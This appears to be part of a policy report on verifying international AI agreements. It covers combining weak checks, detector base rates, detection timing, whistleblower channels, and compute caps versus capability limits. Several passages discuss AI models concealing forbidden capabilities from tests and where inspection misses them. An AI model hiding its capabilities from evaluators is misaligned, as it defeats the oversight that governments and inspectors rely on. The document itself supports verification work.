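One of the three remedies Daley proposes is monitoring with what he calls filterability, which means that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can check what they collected, kept and passed on. A closed computer that outputs only "matches the declaration" would be one example. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state, and it would not limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

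Independent teams should also test claims about how someone might cheat, under assumptions agreed in advance, and publish the conclusions without the methods. Opponents could then no longer cite every imagined trick as proof that verification is impossible. Finally, the two countries should test monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work before governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

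Panda and his co-author James McKeon draw similar advice from their experience of nuclear policy. They warn that uncertainty about a rival encourages worst-case thinking. Fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning, and fear that a rival will reach some AI threshold first could affect planning in the same way. They also urge negotiators to work out definitions early and to prepare the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, technical problems stay solved even if political progress reverses almost overnight, which is a reason to start early.

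Some of this work has started. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how to turn broad safety goals into claims that inspectors can check. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that countries without leading AI laboratories, such as Australia, could do some of the verifying, because they have no laboratory to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. It acknowledges that China would see Australia as less than neutral because of its alliance with the United States.

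### Combining weak checks

Inspectors can use several mediocre checks in place of one excellent one. Suppose satellites, power records and employees' reports each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 78%.

The result depends heavily on the three checks being independent. If they all fail in the same cases, the combined chance of detection is still 40%. More realistically, some cheats may be better at hiding than others. Suppose that half are careless, and each check exposes them 70% of the time, while the other half are careful, and each check exposes them only 10% of the time. Each check still averages 40%, but the combined chance falls to 62%. For the careful cheats it is only 27%, and a government's secret programme would probably be among them.

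False alarms add up too. If each check wrongly flags an honest party 5% of the time, three independent checks produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Inspectors could wait until two of the three checks flag a violation, which would reduce false alarms to 0.7% but cut detection from 78% to 35%.

### What an alarm means when violations are rare

Suppose inspectors test 200 models, two of which conceal a forbidden capability. Their test flags 90% of concealing models and 5% of harmless ones. They should expect 1.8 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would be concealing a forbidden capability. Published detectors often have false-alarm rates above 5% or detection rates below 90%.

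The test is still useful because it narrows 200 models to about 12 that need a closer look. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy is run on those 12, it will flag about 1.6 concealing models and 0.5 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the remaining alarms will be true. But the second test adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as when ordinary fine-tuning triggers both.

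The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how many violations there are, which nobody knows beforehand. If 20 of the 200 models violate the agreement, the first test produces 18 true alarms and 9 false ones, so two thirds of the flagged models are real violations. A government that already distrusts its rival will assume about 20 violations, while the rival will insist on two or none. They will therefore draw different conclusions from the same alarm, each correct given its own assumption. An agreement should specify in advance which further checks follow an alarm and how many must confirm it before anyone declares a violation.

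### Finding a violation in time

If inspectors discover a hidden centrifuge plant late, they may still be able to have it shut before it has made enough uranium for a bomb. With a forbidden AI model, the owner may by then have sent the weights to other sites, and closing the original data centre wouldn't remove those copies. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after the model exists and someone has copied it.

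An annual detection rate can be misleading when a violation takes much less than a year. Suppose that monitors have a 30% chance of noticing a secret project in any month that it operates. They have a 99% chance of noticing a centrifuge plant that runs for a year, but only a 66% chance of noticing a 90-day training run before it ends. If governments need 30 days to confirm the finding and respond, monitors must notice the training run within its first 60 days, and the chance of that is 51%. For a 36-hour fine-tuning run, the chance of noticing it before it ends is under 2%, even if governments can respond immediately.

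Late discovery still has some value. Other governments can impose the penalty that was meant to deter the violation, and they can try to cut off the chips needed to use the model on a large scale. But the new model may make its owner harder to punish, which lowers F in the deterrence formula.

To find violations sooner, Daley wants chips to report on training as it happens, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The parties would also agree in advance on graduated responses, such as extra inspections or suspended market access, so they wouldn't spend the remaining weeks arguing about what to do.

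### Employees, interviews and spies

People can reveal a project that satellites and power meters miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and checks of financial records that might reveal unusual hiring or chip rentals. It also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project. Police could run these in their own country, but running them in a rival country would be espionage and would add to the fear that Daley describes.

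Human sources are more useful against projects that need more people. Parshall points out that splitting a large run across about 130 small sites brings more people into the conspiracy. If one person at each of 131 sites knows about the violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 73%. If only two people know about a run on eight chips, the chance is 2%. Human sources are weakest against small fine-tuning runs, which physical monitoring also misses.

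People's reasons for reporting are clearer than how often they report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% acted for apparently moral reasons, often alongside other motives, and only 13% reported anonymously. Four received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies. Public lists probably leave out many people who stayed anonymous, and they can't include those who kept quiet, so the sample doesn't show how likely a given employee is to come forward.

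The EU's Whistleblower Protection Directive requires confidential reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and the AI Act extends these protections to people who report violations of that act, as *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) explains. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and it can't protect an engineer in an American or Chinese military laboratory. An international agreement would need each party to promise not to punish its own citizens for talking to inspectors, and a government that intends to cheat would probably be reluctant to do so.

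Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make reporting safer. Every employee would visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell from a long visit who had reported something. The parties would agree in advance on what employees can disclose. This could include a general description of a violation and where to look, but not code or weights. Inspectors would also need to confirm they are meeting the right people, for instance by comparing the staff list with publications and asking questions that someone in that job could answer.

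Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's consent, but their sources can disappear. In 1963 McCone noted that Foster was relying largely on intercepted communications to rule out suspicious tremors, and that the Soviets could cut off this source by building land lines. Human sources also raise false alarms, so a tip is a better reason for an inspection than for a penalty. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented mobile germ-weapon laboratories, which the US government cited as evidence before it invaded Iraq in 2003.

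### Warning, compute caps and capability limits

Governments can also reduce the certainty they need by agreeing to looser terms. Daley's proposal would let both countries train any model they like as long as they declare large training runs first. A compute cap would instead forbid runs above a threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research.

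| Bargain | What inspectors would check | When they could notice a violation | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning | Whether anyone is training a large model without declaring it | During training | Dangerous models from small runs or fine-tuning |
| Compute cap | The same, and whether declared runs stay below the threshold | During training | The same, and models that better methods make possible below the threshold |
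| Capability limit | Whether each model fails tests of the forbidden ability | Usually after training | Concealed capabilities and undeclared models of any size |

An advance-warning agreement and a compute cap both require inspectors to find large undeclared runs, but a state has less reason to cheat on the warning agreement. Under that agreement, hiding a run gains the state only surprise, because it could have trained the same model openly. Suppose that surprise is worth 1, a forbidden model is worth 3 and the penalty is 3. By the deterrence formula, inspectors need a 25% chance of detection under the warning agreement and 50% under the cap. A capability limit would also require 50%, including for small runs, where inspectors have the least evidence.

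Daley thinks an agreement to give warning is most plausible when neither side expects a lead to last. A country that believes its lead could become permanent would lose by announcing each step, so it has little reason to join, while the country behind it would welcome the information. Such an agreement also would not stop a declared run that both sides can see is dangerous.

A warning agreement could still help inspectors enforce a capability limit, because each declaration would identify a new model to test and when its training is due to end. Inspectors could then ask for access before the developer releases or copies the model. They would still depend on owners to submit models trained below the declaration threshold, or on somebody to report them.
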